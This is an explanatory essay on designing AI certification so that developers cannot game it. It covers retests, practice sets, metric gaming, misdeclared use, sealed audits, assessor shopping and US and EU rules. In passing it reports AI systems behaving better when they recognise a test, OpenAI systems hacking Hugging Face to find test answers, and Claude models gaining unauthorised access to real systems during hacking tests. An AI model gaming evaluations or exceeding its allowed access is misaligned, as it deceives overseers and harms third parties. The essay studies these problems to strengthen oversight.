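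The rebuilt original chose the right emotion out of four in 53.88% of cases, below the 60% minimum. Technical testing also showed that its confidence in its answers was almost always low, averaging about 27%, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody could tell whether it worked equally well for different groups, because the images had no labels for age, race or gender.

In response to these findings, the researchers added a third collection of images, labelled the people in them and designed a larger network. The new version was right 68.19% of the time, with an average confidence of 78.7%, and the researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

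The repair was real, but the second assessment has weaknesses. The accuracy figures come from different image sets, so some of the gain could reflect easier pictures. The new version's confidence is also about ten points higher than its accuracy. A developer who knows that low confidence caused a failure can raise confidence without making the answers equally reliable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.61%. The researchers left this unfixed because they could not find more images of older people. They noted that older people were not the installation's main audience and that other uses would require a solution. They also assessed their own work, on two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and no outsider checked the result.

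### Testing and fixing with the UK institute

Governments' work with developers comes closest to a repeated cycle of testing and repair for frontier systems, although it doesn't produce a pass or a fail. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science is too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. Instead, its testers look for ways around a model's safeguards and tell the developer what they find.

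OpenAI described this work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, usually in weekly rounds and with tools unavailable to the public, according to a summary on brainai-pro.pages.dev, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. NIST, the US standards agency, credits the joint work with concrete security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

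Such feedback is as detailed as a failure report can be, since the developer learns exactly how an attack works. That level of detail makes sense for a security flaw, which a developer should fix whether or not it affects a verdict. With GPT-5.5, however, the cycle stopped just before the retest because the institute could not check OpenAI's final safeguards.

Even if the testers had spent another six hours on the final version and found nothing, that would have been limited evidence. If new attacks still turned up once every six hours on average, the testers would find none in 37% of six-hour sessions.

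Close cooperation of this kind also has risks, because testers sometimes ask for weaker safeguards or internet access. On August 3, 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI about an incident during a routine test of hacking ability. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, isolates them and handles incident reports.

### Fresh cases and a separate practice set

The simplest protection against fitting to the tested cases is to use new cases for every attempt. The version of the review agent with a list of 24 forbidden texts would then gain practically nothing from it. But the assessor has to keep producing cases, and they must be as difficult as the old ones, because a drop in difficulty could look like a repair.

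An assessor could save money by drawing each test from a large bank of cases, but the protection would weaken as the developer saw more of the bank. Suppose the bank holds 10,000 cases and the developer has received full transcripts from five tests of 400. Those tests covered about 18% of the bank. If the developer has patched every failure it saw, a system with a true failure rate of 6% would fail only about 4.9% of cases in the next test. Its chance of passing would rise from 0.2% to about 2%.

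Tests by human experts take longer to repeat than automated tests. UK AISI estimates that a light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that an extensive manual round can take several weeks. If each attempt requires new expert tests, a developer that needs four attempts could wait months to pass.

The assessor also has to keep new cases away from the system itself, because the developer's AI agents may be able to find cases that are kept secret from its staff. KEYT reported that in 2026 OpenAI's systems hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers.

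A separate practice set largely resolves the dilemma of the failure report. After a failure, the assessor runs the same system on 400 practice cases and gives the developer the full transcripts. The developer gets only the verdict, and perhaps the broad categories of failure, from the cases that decided it. A system that fails 6% of the time would produce about 24 practice failures to study, and the developer could overfit to them without affecting the next verdict. UK AISI already separates its own tasks in a similar way, using some to find out how to get the best performance from a model and others to measure that performance.

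The practice set doubles the number of trials after a failure, and it can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one case out of 400 on average, 400 practice cases have a 37% chance of missing it. The developer could then fail again because of a fault it has never seen. For faults serious enough to cause a failure on their own, such as leaking personal data, the assessor should probably reveal an example and replace that case in later tests.

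For most automated assessments, the best combination seems to be to use fresh cases for each verdict and give developers transcripts from a practice set. The Ladder and the reusable holdout are more useful where new cases are scarce and developers submit hundreds of versions.

### Scores that improve only if harm falls

Fresh cases and a practice set don't help if a developer can improve the score without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem for online platforms. Suppose a regulator uses software to score how harmful each recommended post looks, and limits the average score. A platform could replace a hateful post with a differently worded version that the software scores lower. The average would fall, but users would see just as much hate.

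Their solution is to group versions with the same meaning into classes and give every version the highest score of any in its class. Swapping one wording for another then changes nothing. They prove that, whatever the platform does,

harmful share of recommendations ≤ average score / α + η

Here α is the lowest class score among the harmful classes, and η allows for mistakes in sorting and labelling the posts. In the example, α is 0.85 and the limit on the average score is 0.20, so at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful if there are no sorting mistakes. Without the grouping, one harmful version scores only 0.10, so the same formula gives a useless limit of 200%.

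A similar rule could apply to the review agent. The assessor would write each email address in five ways, such as with symbols, in words or split across two lines, and count a failure if the agent published any of them. Repairing only the spelled-out version would no longer be enough. But the test would need five times as many runs and would be much stricter. An agent that fails on each version 2% of the time, independently, would fail on 9.6% of the groups of five, so the assessor could not keep the 5% threshold without failing many agents that now pass.

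Somebody also has to decide which versions of a post mean the same thing. Burnat and Davidson warn that a chain of small changes, each harmless on its own, can put two quite different posts in the same class. Their guarantee doesn't cover wordings outside the published list or errors from small samples, and they have tested it only on synthetic data.

A developer can also reduce harm by making its system less useful. For example, a review agent that rejects every review never leaks an email address. Chen and colleagues therefore disqualified any repair that made a model refuse significantly more harmless requests. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the disqualified repairs closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. Without that rule, the agents' best-scoring repairs would probably have been the ones that made the models least helpful.

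## Choosing favourable test conditions or a lenient assessor

A developer can also improve its chances of a pass without changing the configuration, either by describing the system's future use in a way that makes the test easy or by choosing a lenient assessor. A digest doesn't reveal either tactic, because the certified configuration and the running one are identical.

### Declaring easy cases

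In deVadoss's procedure, the assessor draws test cases from the mix of situations that the developer declares. Suppose the agent that approves product reviews fails on 2% of plainly written reviews and on 12% of reviews full of slang. If 40% of real reviews are full of slang, the agent fails 6% of the time overall and passes the 400-trial test on 0.2% of attempts. If the developer declares that only 10% are, the agent fails 3% of the time on the resulting test and passes on 46% of attempts. If the developer declares that none are, the agent fails 2% of the time and passes on 89% of attempts.

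A new product has no record of use, so the developer has to forecast its use and can pick the most convenient of several reasonable forecasts without lying outright.

deVadoss's remedy is a penalty that grows as the declaration departs from real traffic, which an app store or a cloud platform could observe. Let there be C kinds of situation, with declared shares q̂ and real shares q*. Each time a real case of kind c arrives, the developer receives the score

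S(q̂, c) = the sum, for i from 1 to C, of (q̂_i − 1{i = c})²

where 1{i = c} is 1 for the kind of case that arrived and 0 for every other kind. If the developer declared 90% plain reviews and 10% slang, a plain review scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and a slang review scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. With 40% slang in real traffic, the average is 0.66. An honest declaration would average 0.48, and any other declaration would average more. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

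The developer then weighs the penalty against the pass. If a pass is worth V and the regulator multiplies the average score by a weight λ, the developer's expected profit is

V × (chance of a pass) − λ × (average score)

If V is 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1, declaring no slang benefits the developer, because it raises the chance of a pass by about 89 percentage points and adds only 0.32 to the penalty. At a weight of 3, the same declaration adds 0.96 to the penalty, and no large misstatement benefits the developer. The developer's best choice is still a tiny misstatement, declaring 60.4% plain reviews instead of 60%, which raises the chance of a pass from 0.20% to 0.22%. deVadoss proves that, under mild conditions, some misstatement benefits the developer at any finite weight, because the gain from a small misstatement is proportional to its size, while the penalty grows with the square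 of its size.

The penalty can still limit how much a misstatement hides. A developer will never accept an extra penalty larger than the value of a pass, so its declaration cannot stray too far from the truth. From this deVadoss derives

p̄(q*) − p̄(q̂) ≤ ½ × (p_max − p_min) × √(C × V / λ)

The left side is the system's failure rate in real use minus its failure rate under the declared mix. On the right, p_max and p_min are its failure rates in the hardest and easiest situations. A declaration can hide more when the situations differ more in difficulty, when there are more kinds of them, or when a pass is worth more, and less when the penalty is heavier. The guarantee is loose. For the review agent at a weight of 3, it allows a hidden difference of up to 4.1 percentage points, although the most profitable misstatement hides only about 0.04 percentage points. Halving the guaranteed limit requires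 four times the weight.

deVadoss also simulated 500 developers. Each system faced a random mix of eight situations, with failure rates between 1% and 12%, and each developer could shift its declaration towards the situations its system handled acceptably. Every developer made whatever shift was most profitable:

| Penalty weight | Developers who do best by being honest | Average chance that an unacceptable system passes |
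|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

The last column covers the 421 systems whose true failure rate was above the 5% threshold. At a weight of 10, the figure is 0.2%, the same as it would be if every developer were honest, so the remaining misstatements have almost no effect. Making every developer completely honest would require a far larger weight. A weight of 1.33 was enough for half of them, but one in ten needed more than 13.8, and one needed 939.

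The formula charges honest developers too, sometimes so much that they would do better not to apply. The simulation doesn't show this flaw because its developers have to apply. An honest declaration for the review agent averages 0.48, so at a weight of 3 the developer would expect to pay 1.44 times what a pass is worth. At a weight of 10, the average honest developer in the simulation would pay nearly eight times the value of a pass. A regulator could fix this by charging only for the difference between the declared and observed shares. The incentive to be honest would be the same, because the part of the charge removed does not depend on the declaration.

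The regulator would also have to define the kinds of situation itself. If the developer could choose the categories, it might declare "reviews in English" as one kind and supply only the plain ones for the test. The mix of situations can also change after approval for reasons nobody foresaw. The system may cause the change itself, for example if customers start writing differently because the agent keeps rejecting them. deVadoss notes that the penalty would then apply to a shift the developer never declared, and leaves the problem open.

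### Sampling real use from a sealed list

An assessor who tests a system on its real traffic doesn't need a forecast. deVadoss's sealed audit tests systems this way, and it also deals with systems that behave better when they recognise a test.

Suppose the review agent will handle 40,000 reviews next month. Before the month begins, the assessor picks 400 numbers between 1 and 40,000 at random, adds a long random string and publishes a digest of the list and the string. Nobody can work out the numbers from the digest, and changing them later would produce a different digest. At the end of the month, the assessor reveals the list and the string so anyone can check them against the digest. A grader then judges what the agent did with those 400 reviews.

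The agent cannot tell which reviews are in the sample, so it cannot behave better in those reviews and, on average, fails as often in them as in real use. In deVadoss's calculations, a system that truly fails 8% of the time, recognises every ordinary test case and fails 60% less often under test will pass an ordinary assessment 37.1% of the time. For a system that truly fails 10% of the time, the figure is 12.2%. Both would almost never pass a sealed audit.

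The digest also restrains the assessor. Without it, a friendly assessor could look through the month's results and then choose 400 good ones.

The same sample can measure how accurate the assessor is. If the assessor estimates a failure rate of r̂ and the true rate is p, the average squared error over the sampled cases is expected to be

p(1 − p) + (r̂ − p)²

which is lowest when the estimate is correct. For a system that fails 6% of the time, an assessor who reports 3% would score worse than one who reports 6% in about 88% of audits with 400 cases. An authority could use these scores over many audits to decide which assessors keep their accreditation.

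A certification result depends on who does the grading. If the grader works for the developer and overlooks half of the failures, a system that fails 6% of the time appears to fail 3% of the time, and its chance of passing rises from 0.2% to 46%. An assessor that grades its own sample can likewise make its estimate look accurate. deVadoss treats independent grading as a requirement for institutions to meet, since no statistical method can supply it. The grader must also be able to tell afterwards whether each action was a failure, without the system detecting which cases are under review. A failure is easy to identify when an agent publishes an email address, but much harder when it gives bad medical advice to someone who never returns.

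A sealed audit also needs a system that is already in use, so it suits renewals and limited trials better than a first approval, which is meant to keep unsafe systems away from the public. A developer who knows which month the audit covers could add human checkers for that month, unless someone verifies that the configuration has not changed. deVadoss has not yet tried the method on a real software agent.

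### Honest assessors who disagree

Companies that sell bonds and similar assets can often choose who rates those assets. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model a seller who can obtain ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favourable. Although every agency in the model is honest and its ratings are correct on average, the published ratings are too high because the most favourable rating is likely to contain an error in the seller's favour. The same effect inflates the score of the best of many variants. If three assessors' estimates of a failure rate each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the lowest will on average be about 0.85 points below the true rate.

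A seller gains more from shopping for ratings when the agencies disagree more. Agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so the seller gains little, but they disagree more about complex ones. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the growing complexity of securities before the 2008 financial crisis could therefore have inflated ratings without any agency becoming less honest. They conclude that more competition among agencies would make the problem worse, because sellers would have more ratings to choose from. The result is theoretical and assumes that investors take published ratings at face value. Investors who suspected shopping could discount every rating, but that would also penalise sellers who had asked only one agency.

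AI assessors can honestly disagree for many reasons. They may count undecidable cases differently, choose different test cases, allow different amounts of thinking time or put more or less effort into finding attacks.

Retrying with one assessor exploits only chance, but a developer that changes assessors can also exploit lasting differences in their methods. Once it knows that one assessor's grading makes a 6% system look like a 3% system, it can go to that assessor first and have a 46% chance of passing on a single attempt. If it passes, even a complete attempt record would show only a first-time pass, and a rule against resubmission would not have prevented it.

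Assessors have a reason to be lenient when the company they assess pays them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this its central objection to current proposals, in which the developer typically selects and pays the organisation that certifies it. Banning fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct form of this incentive. For example, an assessor might charge a developer $1 million a year and expect to keep the client for five years as long as its systems pass. The fee for this year's assessment is the same whether the system passes or fails, but a fail could cost the assessor the other $4 million.

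*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can also influence an assessment through its contract. Developers usually give outsiders access to confidential information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts can give the developer substantial control over when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. A developer can therefore obtain lenient treatment from a strict assessor by negotiating a narrow assignment.

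### Four schemes compared

American legislators have taken up the idea of licensed private assessors, which they call independent verification organizations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would apply to the largest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. California has enacted a voluntary scheme, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme that runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The EU AI Act uses notified bodies, organisations that a national authority has approved to assess certain products.

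| Scheme | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Can the developer replace the assessor? | Who must hear of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a federal list | No rule for these assessors | No rule against it | The Commerce Department and the developer, simultaneously |
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay, at market rates | No rule against it | No duty to report refusals to the state |
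| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from at most five organisations | No rule | No rule against it | No specific duty to report refusals |
| EU AI Act | Usually the developer | The developer | Yes, by applying elsewhere, with some restrictions | The national authority and the other notified bodies |

The developer makes the choice in all four, except that under the EU Act a public authority assesses the system if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution.

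Connecticut's pilot gives developers a choice of standards as well as assessors. Each organisation applying to take part proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, its own measurements and its own target levels. The Department of Consumer Protection reviews these applications and could insist on similar standards, but the law doesn't require it to. If one approved organisation accepts a 5% failure rate and another accepts 8%, a developer whose system fails 6% of the time can pass by choosing the second. The department can withdraw approval from an organisation whose methods prove ineffective or misleading. It must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, which leaves only 15 months for such differences to appear.

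The rules on payment are thin. California forbids assessors to accept terms that make any payment depend on the result, and requires them to have no operational or management dependence on the company they assess. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, it bars audits where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. It also keeps people who were responsible for the audited work at the developer within the past 12 months off the audit. California's governor signed both laws on September 9, 2026, and nine days later ordered officials to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. (AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed, which is wrong.)

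The FRONTIER Act sets stricter independence rules for auditors than for licensed assessors, although assessors have much more discretion and their independence therefore matters more. An auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework, while a licensed assessor judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The section on licensed assessors contains no such rules, but the bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write regulations on their conflicts of interest and funding.

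The bill's strongest protection against shopping is its reporting rule. The licensed assessor must report at least every six months, and the government receives each report at the same time as the developer. A developer that dislikes a report can hire a different assessor for the next one, but it cannot hide the first from the government. It could still dismiss an assessor whose doubts became clear before a report was due. The bill limits this risk by requiring assessors to report within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment at any time to check an earlier one. Requiring a statement from the outgoing assessor with every dismissal would remove most of the remaining risk.

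California has nothing comparable. An assessor's annual report to the state covers its methods, its application details, and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence, but not the systems it refused to approve. The law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. A developer could commission two audits and bring only the favourable one to court, and the other side might never know to ask for the unfavourable one. Connecticut's assessors must share data with the department, which could use this requirement to ask about refusals. As in California, a developer can use a successful verification as evidence in some lawsuits.

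### What Europe does about refusals

The EU AI Act addresses assessor shopping most directly. A developer applying to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other. If the body refuses a certificate, it must give the developer detailed reasons and report the refusal to its national supervising authority and the other notified bodies. The next assessor should therefore know about the refusal before it begins. If the problem is the training data, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

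The duty covers refusals but not withdrawals, so a developer who expects a refusal may be able to withdraw its application and go elsewhere without leaving a record. EU law on medical devices closes this gap by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about withdrawn applications, and manufacturers to declare earlier withdrawals and refusals. The words "the same application" leave a second gap, because a developer who edits a prompt after a refusal can argue that it is submitting a different system. The dispute would resemble the one over which changes count as a "substantial modification". The declaration would be more useful if it covered all earlier versions of the product.

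These rules also apply to few AI systems. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body, and even their developers can usually assess themselves if they follow the official technical standards in full. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's own assessment procedure. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Nobody yet knows how well the exchange of refusals will work for AI.

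### The case for competing assessors

Supporters of licensed private assessors think that governments lack the knowledge to write good tests and cannot keep them up to date. AI Frontiers traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who has argued for a version called "private governance". The state decides which harms companies must prevent, and private organisations compete to find the best ways of checking that they do. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues that a competitive market of assessors can keep pace with the technology if the assessors are accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom has a stake in the idea, having backed SB 813 and written model legislation. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for using the expertise and capacity of private specialists.

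The argument about knowledge is strong because frontier models change within months, and a government laboratory with a fixed test would soon fall behind. A single assessor could also become slow or expensive, or keep making the same mistake with no rival to expose it. Competition on price matters most to small developers, because the cost of an assessment could decide whether they enter a market.

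Assessors compete to give customers what they want. If developers choose the assessor, many will want a quick pass, and inventive assessors will find ways to provide one. Supporters of a market in assessors propose holding them responsible when systems they approved turn out badly. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by taking away an assessor's licence if developers it approved fail to control catastrophic risk adequately. The assessor keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out, which gives assessors a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

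However, the bill protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims can sue only over death or serious injury, and they must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anybody to take the job, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent, which is weak when disasters are rare. An assessor who wrongly approves a system with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe within five years.

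### Assigned assessors and pooled fees

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Participating companies would pay into a common fund. Auditors could still compete on the quality of their methods rather than for developers' favour, and the clearinghouse could give more work to accurate auditors.

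Suppose nine out of ten assessors would give a 6% system a 0.2% chance of passing, while the tenth grades leniently and would give it a 46% chance. A developer who can choose will go to the tenth. If the clearinghouse assigns assessors at random instead, the developer's chance of passing falls from 46% to 4.8%.

Random assignment is less effective if the developer gets a new assessor every time it resubmits. A developer that submits an unchanged system up to ten times, with fresh test cases and a new random assessor each time, has a 39% chance of passing at least once. If the first assessor handles all ten attempts, the chance is 12%, because most developers are never assigned the lenient assessor. A clearinghouse should therefore send resubmissions to the original assessor, unless the developer can show that the assessor made a mistake. A second assessor could hear an appeal on those grounds,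 with both results kept on file.

The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled pay would achieve alone. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than an AI system's behaviour. Still, the experiment tested the whole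 arrangement on real auditors, which nobody has yet done for AI.

The main weakness of the clearinghouse proposal is that paying the fees would be voluntary. A developer that expects a strict assessment could stay out and hire its own auditor. Relying parties might treat that as a bad sign, but only if they knew the difference between the two kinds of audit. A compulsory levy, perhaps based on revenue to protect small developers, would remove the choice.

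Where developers still choose their assessors, some milder rules could help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also recommend waiting periods for people moving between the industry and auditing, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures are easier to introduce than a clearinghouse, but the developer still controls the assessor's future income.

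None of the remedies helps if the assessment is too narrow, because even an honest, independent assessor can miss important failures that fall outside the assignment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

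### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers instead prefers making developers buy liability insurance. Insurers have a financial reason to assess a system carefully, because they have to pay the claims if they underestimate its danger. The developer can still look for the cheapest policy, but an insurer who wins customers by ignoring risks will lose money, whereas a lenient assessor loses nothing until somebody notices the leniency.

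This works best for frequent, moderate harms, such as an agent that leaks personal data or makes bad payments, because insurers can learn from past claims and charge less to developers whose systems cause fewer of them. Rare disasters produce few claims to learn from, and the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. If a system has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $5 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion a year but the insurer's expected payout is only $50 million, so the insurer has reason to care about only a twentieth of the harm.

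Insurance also does little about harms for which victims cannot win compensation, either because they cannot show which system hurt them or because the law gives them no right to it. Insurers may not want to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies, and to require explicit AI cover when buying from frontier companies. If insurance were compulsory, insurers could take over much of the checking of everyday products, but a public body would still have to assign the assessor for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

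## Whether failed attempts should be disclosed to outsiders

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that refuses a certificate reports the refusal to the national authority and the other notified bodies, but a hospital that later buys the system may never learn of it. Regulators, assessors, customers and the public would use this information differently, so it helps to consider what a developer or assessor might disclose separately from who receives it.

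Disclosing only the number of attempts reveals the least, because it doesn't show whether the developer changed the system between them. A list of the configurations shows any changes, and the verdicts show which attempts failed and which the developer abandoned. The reasons for a failure are the most useful information for people deciding whether to trust the system, but also for people planning to attack or copy it.

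A regulator can keep the reasons for a failed attempt confidential and act on them, for example by ordering a recall. Another assessor can use them to check whether an old fault is still there, although graders who know about an earlier failure may judge unclear cases more harshly. Customers mostly want to know whether the system suits their own use. Published details also reach the developer's rivals and people who want to misuse the system.

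### The case for a complete record

Those who rely on a certificate can take earlier failures into account only if they know about them, and a developer who can choose which attempts to disclose will naturally disclose only the passes.

Assessors have little reason to disclose failed attempts themselves. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) uses an economic model to explain why certifiers rarely publish the names of applicants they reject. In the model, sellers prefer certifiers that keep rejections private, so a certifier that publishes them loses business. Strict certifiers would not agree to publish as a group either, because they would all become less attractive to sellers. This happens because sellers choose the certifier, and it would happen even if someone else paid for the certification.

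Bond issuers that disliked a proposed rating have been able to pay the rating agency a "break-up fee", and the agency then might not publish the rating. University admission tests historically disclosed more about earlier attempts, and Farhi and colleagues suggest this is because universities, rather than students, choose the test. But in 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT, began letting students withhold some scores. Critics asked whether it was afraid of losing students to the ACT, which already allowed this.

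In a similar case from AI evaluation, METR ran a pilot in early 2026 that examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that a participant could leave silently at any point before it had approved the release of its non-public information. Nothing indicates that any company did, but readers cannot rule out that a fifth took part and left. METR offered the option partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The pilot had no pass or fail, but in a certification scheme the same option would let a developer leave as soon as a failure looked likely.

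A complete record of attempts has to begin before anybody knows the results. In medicine, a company enters a trial in a public registry before the trial starts, so outsiders can see when a result is missing. An assessment scheme could likewise open an entry when a developer applies and keep it even if the developer withdraws.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes rules for checking AI-written code that would suit a record of certification attempts. Nobody may alter a verdict, and a revised candidate gets a new identity. Each verdict stays linked to the versions of the system, the checking software and the test environment. Under these rules, a developer could not overwrite a failure with a later pass, and an outsider could see whether an improved result came from a change to the system or to the test.

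Records that a company assembles afterwards can have gaps even when it wants to be open. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

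METR has also shown how to record a second attempt fairly. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and found the argument inadequately supported. After Anthropic planned changes, METR wrote an updated review. It published both reviews in May, each with an appendix explaining the differences, and recommended that readers refer to the original, which covered the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the update, outsiders would not have known how much the report had needed external criticism.

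### Falling back on an easier assessor

In a model by Farhi and colleagues, requiring certifiers to publish rejections can leave buyers knowing less about quality, while it never hurts sellers and sometimes helps them.

Suppose there are two assessors. The strict one approves only systems that fail less than 2% of the time, and the lenient one approves any that fail less than 5% of the time. Half of all acceptable systems meet the strict standard, but developers don't know in advance whether theirs does. Customers would pay 100 for a system they knew met the strict standard and 60 for one they knew met only the lenient one. A developer rejected by the strict assessor can go to the lenient one, but the delay costs it 5% of what it would have earned.

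First suppose the assessors keep rejections secret. If customers believed that every developer went straight to the lenient assessor, they would pay 80 for a system with its certificate, the average of 100 and 60. But then any developer would do better to try the strict assessor first, because it would have an even chance of earning 100 and could otherwise earn 80 a little later, for an average of 88. So every developer does this. Customers realise that every system with a lenient certificate has already failed the strict test, and they pay only 60 for it. Developers earn 78.5 on average.

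If assessors must publish rejections, a developer that goes straight to the lenient assessor can show that nobody has rejected its system, so customers pay 80. Trying the strict assessor first still earns only 78.5, because a rejected system now sells for 60. Every developer therefore chooses the lenient assessor. Developers gain 1.5 on average, which is the cost of the delays they now avoid, but customers can no longer tell the better systems from the rest.

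In this example customers don't lose money, because they always pay what they expect a system to be worth. Farhi and colleagues also consider a market in which some customers value the product more than others and each seller sets a single price. Less information can lead sellers to choose a price that everybody will pay, which gives the keenest customers a bargain, or a price that only the keenest will pay, which leaves customers worse off. Publishing rejections can also lower quality when developers decide how much to invest in it, because once everybody goes to the lenient assessor, a developer earns nothing extra for exceeding its standard.

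The argument applies only if some assessor is easier to pass and its certificate is still worth having. Connecticut's pilot could produce such an assessor, since each approved organisation may propose its own level of acceptable risk. If every assessor applies the same threshold equally strictly, a rejected developer has no easier assessor to turn to.

The model's assumption that tests never make mistakes matters more for safety. Even the lenient certifier always rejects "abysmal" products, the ones no buyer would want, so a hidden rejection can conceal only that an acceptable product isn't excellent. In a real assessment, a system that fails 6% of the time may pass because of luck or generous grading, and an earlier rejection may be the only warning. Perfect tests also leave no reason to try the same certifier twice, so the model doesn't cover secret retries.

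Buyers in the model can also infer the hidden rejections. Farhi and colleagues accept that the case for compulsory disclosure would be stronger if buyers were naive. Many people who see a safety certificate will not work out which other assessors might have refused one.

Developers may avoid strict assessors if a failure becomes public, and this part of the argument does carry over. A regulator could respond by requiring every assessor to report the result against both standards. In the example, a developer would then earn 100 or 60 with equal probability. The average is 80, the same as with the lenient certificate, minus any extra cost of the more detailed test. Customers would again know which systems were better.

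### Tests a company would rather not run

Disclosure may also discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that can test a product for free until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. Both want to keep safe products on the market and withdraw unsafe ones, but the regulator needs more confidence than the company that a product is safe before keeping it.

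As a simplified example, suppose an AI system already on sale is 80% likely to be safe. The regulator will leave it on the market if it is at least 70% likely to be safe, while the company would accept 30%. One more round of tests is possible. If the system is safe, the tests have an 85% chance of proving it safe. If it is unsafe, they have a 20% chance of proving it unsafe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which lowers the chance that the system is safe to 43%. The regulator would then withdraw the system, although the company would rather keep it on the market.

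If the regulator sees every result, testing gives the company a 28% chance of losing the product over an inconclusive result and only a 4% chance of proving a danger that it would itself want to act on. The company therefore runs no tests, and the system stays on sale. If the company can test in private, it runs the tests, withdraws the system if they prove it unsafe and otherwise keeps quiet. The regulator knows this, so when the company says nothing, the regulator raises its estimate of the probability that the system is safe from 80% to 83% and takes no action.

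The result changes if the company is more cautious. With a standard of 40% instead of 30%, it would run the tests even if the regulator were watching. For 1,000 systems of this kind, the average results would be:

| Company's standard | Regulator sees results? | Does the company test? | Unsafe systems left on sale | Safe systems withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | No | 200 | 0 |
| 30% | No | Yes | 160 | 0 |
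| 40% | Yes | Yes | 0 | 120 |
| 40% | No | Yes | 160 | 0 |

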